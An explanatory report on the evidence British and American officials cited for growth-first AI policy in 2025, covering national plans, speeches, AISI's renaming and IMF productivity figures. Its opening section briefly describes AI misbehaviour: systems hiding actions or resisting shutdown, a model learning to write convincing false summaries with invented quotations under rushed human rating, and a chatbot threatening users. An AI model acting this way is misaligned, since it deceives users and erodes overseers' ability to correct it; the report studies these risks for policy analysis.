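# The evidence officials used to justify opportunity-first AI policy in 2025

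## The 2025 policy turn and the kinds of evidence behind it

Opportunity-first AI policy is government policy whose main stated aim is economic growth, wide use of AI or national advantage, with preventing severe harm second. The British and American governments both adopted this kind of policy in 2025. Both had put more emphasis on safety in late 2023. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Two days later governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems.

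Late in the term of Britain's Conservative government, rumours were widespread of a law on AI safety, most likely covering frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), as the law firm Taylor Wessing recalled in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). Soon after Labour took office in 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, instead asked Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, for a plan to build up the British AI industry and spread its products through the economy.

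Officials in both countries gave reasons for the change and cited studies for some of them. A sound study can still be irrelevant to the danger that the new policy made a secondary concern, so that danger needs to be defined first.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI contributes to harm on the scale of mass casualties, or to people permanently losing control of AI systems. The term does not cover voice-cloning fraud, biased decisions or false medical advice, although these already do real damage.

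Misuse occurs when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building weapons or attacking computer networks. The AI system gives them some ability they lacked, so what matters is how much more they can do with it than with a search engine and a library. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an expert review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this difference marginal risk, and it is hard to measure. In some experiments, a general-purpose system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access did, but an attacker would still need considerable expertise and material to carry out such a plan.

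Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It could happen passively, if people hand decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely to check, or if they trust the systems and stop checking. Most of the research concerns an active form, in which the system itself undermines oversight, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Bengio and his colleagues argue that the active form requires a system to have abilities that would let it get round human control, and to use them. In January 2025 they reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked these abilities, but found experts split about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but thought the stakes high enough to deserve attention.

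The usual explanation for why a system would use such abilities against the people running it is misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train a model partly by rewarding some outputs over others, and the rewards can encourage behavior they did not want. In one experiment that Bengio and his colleagues describe, people under time pressure rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were convincing but increasingly false, including invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a simple game-playing system for picking up a coin that at first always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old spot and ignored the coin.

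Neither system endangered anybody. Misalignment alone falls well short of loss of control, since an operator can switch off a chatbot that threatens its users, as an early version of one leading model did. Loss of control also need not end in catastrophe. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The worry is about misaligned aims in a system much more capable than those of early 2025, and Bengio and his colleagues call the probability of that outcome particularly contested.

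Misuse and loss of control can overlap, for example if someone instructed a capable system to resist interference and disregard all later orders. But evidence about one is usually weak evidence about the other. A model that gives no useful help to someone planning a poisoning might still deceive its developers, and a model that always obeys might be very effective in an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates them, listing biological, chemical and cyber attacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

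### The events of 2025

The change took about six months.

- 13 January: The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out, with 50 recommendations by Clifford on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services and business.
- 23 January: President Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's order three days earlier according to the legal database CounselStack, signed Executive Order 14179. In it, under the title that the Federal Register printed, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and told his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days. He also told them to look for any measure under Biden's order that stood in the way.
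- Late January: Bengio and his fellow experts, 96 people in all, published the first full *International AI Safety Report*. The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support it, and 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel.
- February: France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the American vice president, J.D. Vance, spoke on 11 February. Britain declined to sign the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI because it lacked "practical clarity", as the trade outlet Computing reported in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.
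- 14 February: Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* was the press release for the occasion.
- June: The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 23 July: The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, as Mary Ford (2025) set out in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

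*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the British plan as a shift in tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". That description also fits the American documents. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page begins by describing a race for global dominance.

Still, this was a change of priority, and neither government stopped work on severe risk. Clifford asked for continued support for UK AISI. When Kyle renamed it, he promised that its work "won't change". The American plan gave CAISI the job of testing whether frontier models could help with weapons and cyber attacks, and it called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, according to a summary by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In *Ten Highlights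 of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock (2025) particularly welcomed the part on testing.

Nearly everything on those lists is misuse. Loss of control still appears, but less prominently and mainly as a research subject. The American plan includes a programme to make AI systems easier to understand and control, justified by the unpredictability of AI in military settings.

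The dates also affect what each set of officials could have read. Clifford's plan and Trump's order both came before the full international report, so they could have drawn only on the interim version of May 2024. The American plan came nearly six months after the full report, so it could have drawn on that version.

### Four ways of treating evidence

Officials who change a policy can cite research, assert a claim without a source, ignore research that bears on the decision, or contest it.

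Kyle cited research when he explained UK AISI's new name to Parliament. His written statement of 24 February, *AI Security Institute* (2025), cites Bengio's report for the possibility that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The report is public, and it supports both this point and his caveat that nobody yet knows the full extent of such risks. He cited it in favour of caution, though his statement opens with the government's plans for growth.

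In the first section of his January order, Trump referred to existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", but the order gives no study, figure or example to support this claim. He used stronger language in a further order in December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote of his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". Executive orders rarely cite research, so the lack of references means less here than it would in a long strategy document, but it still leaves readers with nothing to check.

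The clearest case of ignoring evidence is the UK government's plan. None of Clifford's 19 footnotes, which cover subjects such as graduate numbers, procurement and time savings at work, concerns catastrophic risk, although research on it was available. Bengio's interim report had been out for eight months, and the British institute served in the secretariat of the full report. The plan and the full report both came out that January, and Kyle wrote a foreword to each, sharing the one in Bengio's report with the French minister Clara Chappaz. The omission may have an innocent explanation. Kyle had asked for a plan about opportunities, and Clifford may have thought that severe risk was the business of the institute whose funding he was defending. Whatever the reason, the plan contains no evidence for or against giving catastrophic risk less weight.

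To contest evidence is to name a finding and give reasons for thinking it wrong. The American plan comes close in one place, where it calls for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that also houses CAISI. CSET noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The example is imperfect because the dispute was over which subjects belong in a document about risk, and it did not address the evidence on mass-casualty harm.

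### What an analysis has to address

A citation lets a reader trace a claim. Whether the source supports the decision is a separate matter, and it depends on what risk is. Bengio and his colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. An analysis that justifies giving catastrophic risk less weight therefore has to address at least one of these questions:

1. How likely is the harm?
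2. How bad would it be?
3. What would a given policy do to its likelihood or its severity?

An example with invented numbers shows how the questions are related. If a disaster has a chance p of happening over some period and would kill S people, the expected number of deaths is p × S. A safety rule that lowers the chance from p to q saves (p − q) × S lives on average. If the chance is one in a thousand and the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and a rule that halves the chance saves 500 lives. An opponent of the rule could argue that the true chance is one in a million, that the disaster would kill only a thousand people, or that the rule would not change the chance. Any one of these, if true, would seriously weaken the case for the rule. Even someone who thinks the danger is enormous could make the last argument, because q can equal p however large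 p is.

The sum is incomplete because a count of deaths does not capture permanent loss of control, and because many people would pay more to avoid an irreversible disaster than its average toll suggests. But these objections concern how to answer the second question, and the other two remain.

The largest economic figure in the UK government's plan is the £400 billion that Clifford wrote AI adoption could add to the British economy by 2030. His footnote cites a Public First publication on Google's impact in the UK. Even if the figure is exactly right, a government can learn from it only what it might gain from AI, not how likely a catastrophe is, how large it would be, or how any safety measure would affect either.

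Governments often accept risks for the sake of benefits, and a large enough benefit could outweigh a real danger. But an official who uses the £400 billion figure to argue against a safety rule needs evidence that the rule would forfeit part of the money, and an estimate of the risk to compare with that loss. Kyle did not accept that safety and growth compete. He told UK Parliament that none of the promised prosperity was possible unless the country could mitigate the risks of AI.

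The same three questions apply to all the evidence below, including growth projections, estimates of the cost of regulation, the argument that AI is a normal technology, and developers' own test results. Sometimes the evidence bears on them only indirectly. Comparisons of American and Chinese AI, for instance, don't directly show how likely or severe a disaster would be, but they could matter to the third question if restraint at home merely moved the most capable systems abroad. Competition can also raise the risk because, as Bengio and his colleagues point out, companies and countries may accept larger risks to stay ahead.

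## What national AI strategies said about catastrophic risk

The American and British governments each published a national AI plan in 2025, and officials added speeches, letters and an executive order. These texts show how officials described severe risk while explaining the new policy, and what support they offered for it. This section begins with the American plan because it came last and refers back to Trump's order and Vance's Paris speech.

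### The footnotes of the American plan

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) has 30 footnotes. Fourteen cite statutes, the oldest being the Communications Act of 1934. Nine cite executive orders, one cites a presidential memorandum, five cite federal agency documents, and one cites Vance's speech. Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios (science and technology), David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security) signed the introduction.

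Most of these references are to legal powers an agency could use. For example, the advisers want employers to pay for AI training tax-free, and a footnote cites the relevant section of tax law. That makes the recommendation easier to carry out but is no reason to think it wise.

The agency documents come closer to evidence. Two are memoranda on how the government should use and buy AI, and another is an Energy Department page about PermitAI, a project meant to speed up permitting. The advisers cite the AI Risk Management Framework only because they want parts of it removed. They also cite *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, by Haiying Guan, James Horan and Andrew Zhang, to support a proposal about forged evidence in court. The paper evaluates systems for analysing deepfakes and contains the only test of AI systems in the notes. The advisers cite no growth model, no benchmark of what AI can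 do and no study of catastrophic risk.

Many of the plan's factual claims have no source. The advisers wrote that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid, that other countries have moved far ahead in gathering scientific data, and that slow adoption is what now holds AI back. These claims may be right, but a reader who doubts them has to look elsewhere. The advisers' warnings about weapons and cyber attacks have no footnotes either, so the plan's lack of risk research is weaker evidence of bias than it would be in a document full of economic studies.

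The plan would gather some of the missing evidence. NIST, the federal standards body, would help measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare and agriculture. A new research hub in the Labor Department would study AI's effect on jobs and plan for a range of possible levels of impact. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The advisers did not propose asking anyone which regulations prevent harm, nor did they propose scenario planning for disasters as they did for the labour market.

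### Vance's speech in Paris

Only one footnote supports a general argument against restricting AI, and it cites a speech by Vance. The advisers quoted his claim that restriction "would mean paralyzing one of the most promising technologies" in generations, and wrote that "that is why" Trump had rescinded the Biden administration's "dangerous actions" on his first day. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, three weeks before Vance spoke on 11 February. The speech can explain the administration's reasoning, but officials cannot have weighed it as evidence when making the decision.

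Vance's speech also contains little evidence of its own. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, that American systems would be free from ideological bias, and that AI would create jobs and make workers more productive without ever replacing human beings.

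His one statistic was a forecast that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably more than half of it in the United States. He gave no source for it. He used it to illustrate the benefits of an "open regulatory environment", but a spending forecast cannot show that light regulation caused the spending, and it is irrelevant to the chance or scale of a disaster. He also described the burden of European rules on small firms, again without a source.

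Vance's most substantial argument was that the people who most aggressively demanded regulation were very often companies that already led the market, and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the incumbent. This suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford lawyers and tests that a start-up cannot, and so may gain from an expensive rule that does nothing for safety. But a company's motive for warning about a danger is weak evidence on whether the danger exists, and companies were not the only ones giving warnings. Bengio and his fellow experts had published their report about two weeks before the speech, and Vance did not mention it.

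He did not explain why the safety concerns were mistaken, either. In the speech's best-known line, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and he went straight on to power plants and chip factories. His example of AI going wrong was image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He concluded that AI systems must not carry ideological bias.

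Near the end he told the audience about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said that AI, like such weapons, is dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse, where the danger depends on the user, but it fits loss of control poorly, because a sword can't act without a person directing it.

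Vance added that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He did not list the concerns that would remain. Theft and misuse of AI seems to be one, because he promised to protect American AI and chips from both, and to block authoritarian governments that were using stolen AI for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He did not discuss what an AI system might do against the wishes of the people running it. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

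### Trump's order

Executive Order 14179, which the plan cites in its first footnote, contains even less about danger. In its purpose section, Trump credited America's lead in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He wrote that to keep that lead, the country had to develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", the only requirement in that section for AI systems themselves.

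The order's policy section gives human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as reasons for wanting global dominance. Severe harm could fall under national security, and Trump made his national security adviser one of the three people responsible for the plan. That may help explain why the plan has sections on weapons and cyber attacks, although the order's stated purpose does not call for them.

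On 20 January, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI through item (ggg) of a separate executive order. He left Biden's 14 January order on building AI infrastructure in force until 23 July, when he replaced it on the day the Action Plan came out, according to CounselStack. After the 2023 order was revoked, Trump's advisers described it as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Their footnote for that claim cites the order itself, which sets out Biden's requirements but does not estimate what they would cost or what harm they might prevent.

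### Dangers in the body of the American plan

Despite the tone of its introduction, the Action Plan contains several serious passages on risk. The last of its three overall principles is that the country must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing its technology, and must watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The introduction to the White House web page summarising the plan includes no similar principle. The page covers severe risk mainly in the headings near the bottom of its list.

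America's AI Action Plan gives its plainest warning in the section on frontier models, which says that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyber attacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan recommends that CAISI test for these risks in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyber security. One reason it gives is that American models lead the field, so their risks are likely to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. That is a reason to test American models even for someone who completely trusts American companies.

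The plan is much less clear about what should follow from a bad test result. It does not require developers to submit models for testing, and it sets no level of danger at which a company would have to delay a release. Testing could still reduce risk, since a developer that learns of a problem may fix it. But developers would choose whether to do so, and the advisers did not estimate how much the risk would fall.

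The advisers were firmest about biological risk. They wrote that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The danger arises partly because companies make DNA to order and post it to customers. The advisers wanted to require every institution with federal research money to use suppliers that check both the ordered sequence and the buyer's identity, and to enforce the rule instead of relying on institutions to vouch for themselves. They also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which matters because a buyer refused by one company can try the next. The proposal does not reach buyers without federal funding, and the advisers gave no evidence on how many dangerous orders the screening would catch.

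The passage closest to loss of control is about research. The advisers acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They proposed a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, to study interpretability (what happens inside a model), robustness (the ability to keep working when someone feeds a model misleading inputs) and "AI control systems", which they did not define. Researchers who worry about loss of control would want all of this work done. But the reason the advisers gave was that unpredictability makes it hard to use AI fully in defence and other settings "where lives are at stake". They did not mention that an unpredictable system might resist correction.

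The plan does not contain the phrase "loss of control" or the words "misalignment", "existential" and "catastrophic". It does use "alignment", but in one place this means agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, for which CAISI is to test Chinese models, and in another it means agreement among allies on export controls. "Safety" appears in the body of the text only as part of "safety-critical". A word search can miss a danger described in other terms, and the passage on poorly understood models shows that the advisers knew of one of the facts behind the worry. But the plan never describes a system that people could no longer correct or stop.

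The advisers came closer to treating the model itself as the source of danger when the model was foreign. CAISI is to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Backdoors are hidden functions that somebody could trigger later, and they would still be a form of misuse because a hostile government would have put them there. The advisers also asked agencies to prepare for AI failures in critical services by adding AI to the existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents.

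Two other parts of the plan bear on severe risk, though the advisers did not make the connection. One encourages open-weight models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The advisers listed the advantages for start-ups, organisations with sensitive data and academic research. They did not mention that a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a later test shows that the model helps with building weapons, people with copies can still use it for that purpose. The advisers' section on frontier models suggests such a result is possible.

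America's AI Action Plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and limit the funding if those rules might make it less effective. It said the government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that are not unduly restrictive, but it did not define "prudent" or make an exception for laws aimed at preventing mass-casualty harm. It was therefore unclear whether passing such a law would put a state's federal funding at risk.

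### Safety in the British plan

Clifford wrote more about regulation than Trump's advisers did and was friendlier to it. He called Britain's "pro-innovation approach to regulation" a strength that the government should preserve. He wrote that it must also protect people from "the most significant risks presented by AI", though without "blocking the path" to its benefits. He did not say what those risks were. Even in the section on safety, he did not include biological weapons, cyber attacks by AI or loss of control among the dangers he discussed.

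That section has one footnote, number 12. Clifford argued that regulation and safety work can themselves bring growth, and his examples were regulatory sandboxes and Britain's cyber security industry. Sandboxes let firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and he credited them with helping British financial start-ups. The footnote cites an NHS document on AI regulation, a Bank for International Settlements study of sandboxes and fintech funding, and a government analysis of the cyber security sector. This is evidence that some rules help business, which counts against the view that regulation always slows growth, but it does not address how dangerous frontier models are.

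Clifford's notes cite more outside research than the American ones, including Stanford University's AI Index, a French government commission and the Tony Blair Institute. But the only source for his two claims about time saved at work is "Business leader interviews, August 2024", which nobody outside the project can check.

His main recommendation on safety, number 23, was to support and expand UK AISI's research on testing models, on the foundations of safety and on making society more resilient. His reasons were that UK AISI had been the first such institute to test frontier models before their release, that it was a growing source of international influence, and that it needed money to keep attracting researchers. These are good reasons for a government to value an institution, but he did not explain in that paragraph what dangers the institute was looking for.

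The plan repeatedly treats safety as a national asset. Clifford listed leadership on AI safety as one of Britain's four strengths, alongside start-ups and research talent. In his foreword, Kyle wrote that Britain should lead in seizing the opportunities of AI "as we have done on AI safety", as though that task were finished. Clifford also argued that the countries that build advanced systems will decide how they work, "including their approach to safety", and he used this to support state backing for British AI companies.

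The argument has some force, since a government has more influence over a developer based in its own country. But it assumes that this influence outweighs whatever risk another competitor adds, and Clifford did not discuss that risk. He predicted that systems would "very soon" be able to take an objective, then reason, plan and act to achieve it. Such systems would have some of the abilities required for an active loss of control, but he presented them only as a sign of how much value was coming. Overall, he argued that underinvesting in AI was riskier than overinvesting, a judgement he called an "asymmetric bet".

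In Recommendation 28, he proposed that each regulator publish, every year, how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth in its sector, with figures such as the time it took to decide on licences. If that failed, he suggested that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance", which could license AI products for trial in place of the ordinary sector rules and accept liability for the results. The proposal concerned particular applications, tried at small scale first, and not frontier models. Even so, regulators would have had to report publicly on the innovation they enabled, with no matching duty to report on severe harm they had prevented.

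### A promised law

The government published its reply on 13 January, the same day as the plan, with a foreword by Prime Minister Keir Starmer. He called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and mentioned safety once, as something Britain had already built. The reply to recommendation 23 is much more specific than the foreword.

In it, the UK government agreed to confirm UK AISI's funding through its coming spending reviews. It also promised to consult on a law to protect the public from the "critical risks" of the next and most powerful models, and said it intended to make UK AISI a statutory body. The delivery date was spring 2025.

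Clifford had asked for only part of this. He wanted the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, and he wanted any regulation to preserve the trust that UK AISI had built with developers. Ministers added the reference to critical risks, and their claim concerned the next generation of models rather than those then on sale. None of the 2025 American texts discussed here contains a comparable commitment to legislate on severe risk.

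However, the commitment was only to consult on legislation, not to introduce a bill. The reply does not define "critical risks", cite evidence about them, or specify what developers would have to do. The first purpose it gives for the legislation is "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth".

### How Kyle explained the new name

When Kyle renamed UK AISI a month later, he explained the change slightly differently to two audiences. The public explanation was a press release that the UK government issued on 14 February, while he was at the Munich Security Conference. It describes the institute's focus as serious risks "with security implications", and all the dangers it names begin with a person who intends harm: the development of chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.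 The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Ten days later Kyle made a written statement, published by UK Parliament, that repeats the list and adds the passage about dangers that might come from the models themselves, citing Bengio's report. Kyle (2025) made the same point in nearly the same words in a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote in both that the country must not ignore these risks as it put AI into its economy and critical infrastructure.

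This is the clearest acknowledgement of loss of control in any of the British or American texts, and the press release has no equivalent. The omission need not be sinister, since press releases are short, and weapons and child abuse are easier to explain than an AI system that people can no longer correct. But most people who heard about the renaming would have heard the press release's account.

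Kyle's letter to Onwurah also makes a claim that the press release lacks, that the AI capabilities "most relevant to national security" had shown a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months. This trend bears directly on the likelihood of severe misuse and supports more caution. Kyle gave no source, but the claim may well have come from the model-testing institute his department was responsible for.

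Kyle presented the new name as a better description of what the institute had always done, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that the focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle also told Onwurah that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. The change made explicit that the institute did not cover bias and free speech, and Kyle pointed to other programmes in his department that did. It is less clear whether the institute would still study societal resilience, a subject on which Clifford had recommended that UK AISI expand its research. Neither the press release nor the two texts for Parliament mention it, but Kyle had promised that the work would not change, so the omission from three short announcements is weak evidence that the research stopped.

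The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic, an American developer of frontier models, to explore uses of its AI in public services. UK Sovereign AI, a government unit that Clifford had proposed a month earlier, made the deal, and the institute that tests models was a separate body. Still, ministers announced a tougher stance on risk alongside a partnership with a company whose models their own scientists examine.

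### Which risks survived

The table compares the texts. Its last column covers only evidence about severe risk, so it leaves out the economic and legal sources.

| Text | Words for severe risk | Who was to act | Evidence cited on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, reply to the plan, January | "critical risks" from the next generation of models | The technology department, through a proposed law, and UK AISI as a statutory body | None |
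| UK government, AI Opportunities Action Plan, January | "the most significant risks presented by AI" | UK AISI | None |
| Federal Register, Executive Order 14179, January | None in its purpose or policy; national security is an aim | Three presidential advisers, who were to write a plan | None |
| Roll Call, Vance's Paris speech, February | Theft and misuse of AI by authoritarian governments | The Trump administration | None |
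| UK government, press release on UK AISI, February | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, crime | UK AISI, with the Home Office on crime | None |
| UK Parliament, Kyle's statement, February | The same, and risks "from the models themselves" | UK AISI | The International AI Safety Report |
| The White House, America's AI Action Plan, July | "novel national security risks" from cyber attacks and weapons; harmful pathogens | CAISI for testing; research funders and the White House science office for biology | None |

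Misuse was the catastrophic risk that the strategies retained most fully. The British and American governments both named biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and each assigned the testing of frontier models to a public body. The American advisers criticised regulation more harshly than Clifford did, but they went into more detail on biology. Misuse probably kept its place partly because it involves human adversaries, whom defence ministries, police forces and intelligence agencies already exist to deal with. Officials can also take the threat seriously without doubting that AI is good for the country.

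Loss of control received less attention. In Britain, it remained only in one properly sourced passage that Kyle addressed to Parliament. The American plan keeps only the related research programme. Neither plan mentions misalignment, the usual explanation for how people might lose control of AI, or repeats the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" that governments had agreed on at Bletchley.

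Officials deliberately removed other subjects. Trump's advisers wanted misinformation, climate change and diversity taken out of the federal risk framework, and Kyle ruled bias and freedom of speech out of UK AISI's focus. None of these subjects is a catastrophic risk as defined here, and dropping them could even have left more time for the severe ones. Officials explained these removals openly but gave no such explanation for loss of control. None of the texts in the table contains an argument that it is unlikely, would do little damage or could not be prevented by governments.

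## Growth and productivity projections

For much of 2025, British ministers cited an estimate of economic growth from AI, though they cited very little research on severe risk. The best-known version of the estimate is in the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the press release that launched Clifford's plan. Ministers attributed it to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and wrote that AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if Britain fully embraced it. The gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade.

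### Where the 1.5 points came from

The source is a short box by the economist Marina M. Tavares in *Slowdown in Global Medium-Term Growth* (2024), a chapter of the IMF's April 2024 World Economic Outlook. Tavares used Britain as her example because its workforce is highly exposed to AI and it has good data on what households own. In one scenario, AI mostly helps people whose jobs it complements, and output ends up almost 10% higher. In the other, AI also makes the whole economy more productive, and output ends up 16% higher. Most of the gain comes in the first decade. She wrote that productivity gains should "range from 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year".

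Tavares did not explain how she got from the scenarios to the yearly rates, but the arithmetic fits. Growth of 1.5% a year for ten years compounds to 16%, and a little over 0.9% a year compounds to almost 10%. The ministers, who left out the 0.9% rate, were therefore very probably using the more optimistic scenario spread over a decade.

If so, much of the 1.5 points comes from investment. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain. In Tavares's second scenario it rises by almost 4%, while output rises by 16%. In a textbook growth model, a 4% rise in total factor productivity would raise output by about 6% once firms had invested to match. The rest presumably comes from AI systems and other capital taking over work that people do now. Households would not gain the full 16%, because somebody has to pay for that capital. Tavares found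 that workers' incomes would rise by 2% at the bottom and almost 14% at the top.

She also attributed Britain's high range to its digital infrastructure, skilled workers, capacity for innovation and regulatory framework. Existing regulation was therefore one of the strengths behind the figure ministers used to promote a plan for faster adoption.

IMF staff were much more cautious when they forecast the British economy three months later. The IMF's regular review, *United Kingdom 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024), estimated long-term potential growth at 1.3% a year. Staff thought AI might raise growth above that, with "high uncertainty" about its effect on productivity, and cited Tavares's box and a far more pessimistic paper by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The next review, *United Kingdom* (2025), came out four months after the ministers' press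 release and put medium-term potential growth at 1.4%. Adding even the lower end of Tavares's range to the earlier baseline would have given more than 2%, so the IMF had published the scenario without adopting it as a forecast.

### How ministers worded it

The caveats changed from one statement to the next. Before the plan came out, the government said in a description kept in the OECD's online AI policy database that the effect depended on how AI developed and spread, and that "realisation could be gradual". In April 2025 a technology minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, repeated the first caveat but not the one about timing, in a written answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Press coverage of the launch included fewer conditions. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that Starmer would claim up to £47 billion in annual gains.

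In July, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, said in an answer reprinted as Parallel Parliament's *Business* (2025) that the gain of up to 1.5 points would follow "if we embrace it fully and safely". Tavares's box has no condition about safety. Livermore's wording fits Kyle's claim that prosperity depends on dealing with the risks, but the IMF estimate is not evidence for that claim.

By November ministers had changed their source. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that the OECD expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth, which she said was worth £55 billion to £140 billion of output in 2030. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) gives the same figures, with footnotes to the OECD paper and to an explanation of the conversion into pounds. This was a clear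 improvement on January 2025, because ministers now gave both ends of the range and readers could look up the method.

Kyle had used a smaller number before Labour took office. The accountancy body ICAEW reported in *UK could net £59bn through better tech use* that he told an audience that spreading existing technology through the economy would raise national productivity by 0.5%. He took that figure from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget forecaster.

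### What £47 billion measures

The £47 billion does not come from Tavares's box, and the press release gives it after the 1.5 points without showing how it was calculated. The IMF (2025) expected British GDP to be £3,089 billion in 2026 and £3,203 billion in 2027, so £47 billion is about 1.5% of GDP in either year.

A productivity boost of 1.5 points a year builds up, however, because each year's gain carries into the next. If GDP would otherwise stay at its 2026 level, the boost adds about £46 billion of output in the first year, £93 billion in the second and £496 billion in the tenth. The average over the ten years is about £267 billion a year, more than five times the ministers' figure.

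Ministers took the top of the IMF's range, a boost to growth of 1.5 percentage points a year, but understated what it would be worth. Most people would take "£47 billion each year over a decade" to mean that the country would be £47 billion better off in a typical year, but a boost of less than 0.3 points a year would be enough to produce that. At 1.5 points, £47 billion is roughly how much larger the gain would become each year. Most likely, an official multiplied GDP by 1.5% and did not add up the gains over the decade.

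Other conversions into pounds include gains that accumulate over several years. *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, by the consultancy BCG, equated 0.3 to 0.8 points a year with £400 billion to £1 trillion over a decade. The ministers' £47 billion a year comes to £470 billion over a decade, near the bottom of BCG's range, although their growth rate is almost twice BCG's highest. The government's later figure of £140 billion in 2030 must also include several years of gains, because 1.3% of one year's GDP is only about £40 billion.

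The similar figure of £45 billion a year is a separate estimate that Kyle's former department produced for a review of digital government. Kanishka Narayan, a minister there, cited it in another answer on Parallel Parliament in September 2025 as the potential gain within the public sector.

### How economists build these projections

Most projections start from tasks, such as drafting a letter or reading a scan, because AI rarely takes over a whole job at once. The economist then estimates three things:

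1. the share of the economy's work that AI could do or speed up;
2. the share of that work on which firms will actually use it within the period, usually ten years;
3. the average saving on each task where they do.

Multiplying the three gives the approximate gain in total factor productivity. This follows from a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten, which shows that, for small changes, a cost saving in one activity raises total factor productivity in proportion to that activity's weight in GDP. If AI makes tasks worth 5% of GDP 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5%.

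Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, has the best-known version of this calculation, for the United States. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and that using it would be profitable for only about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%, but labour is only part of the cost of most work, so he used an overall saving of 14.4%.

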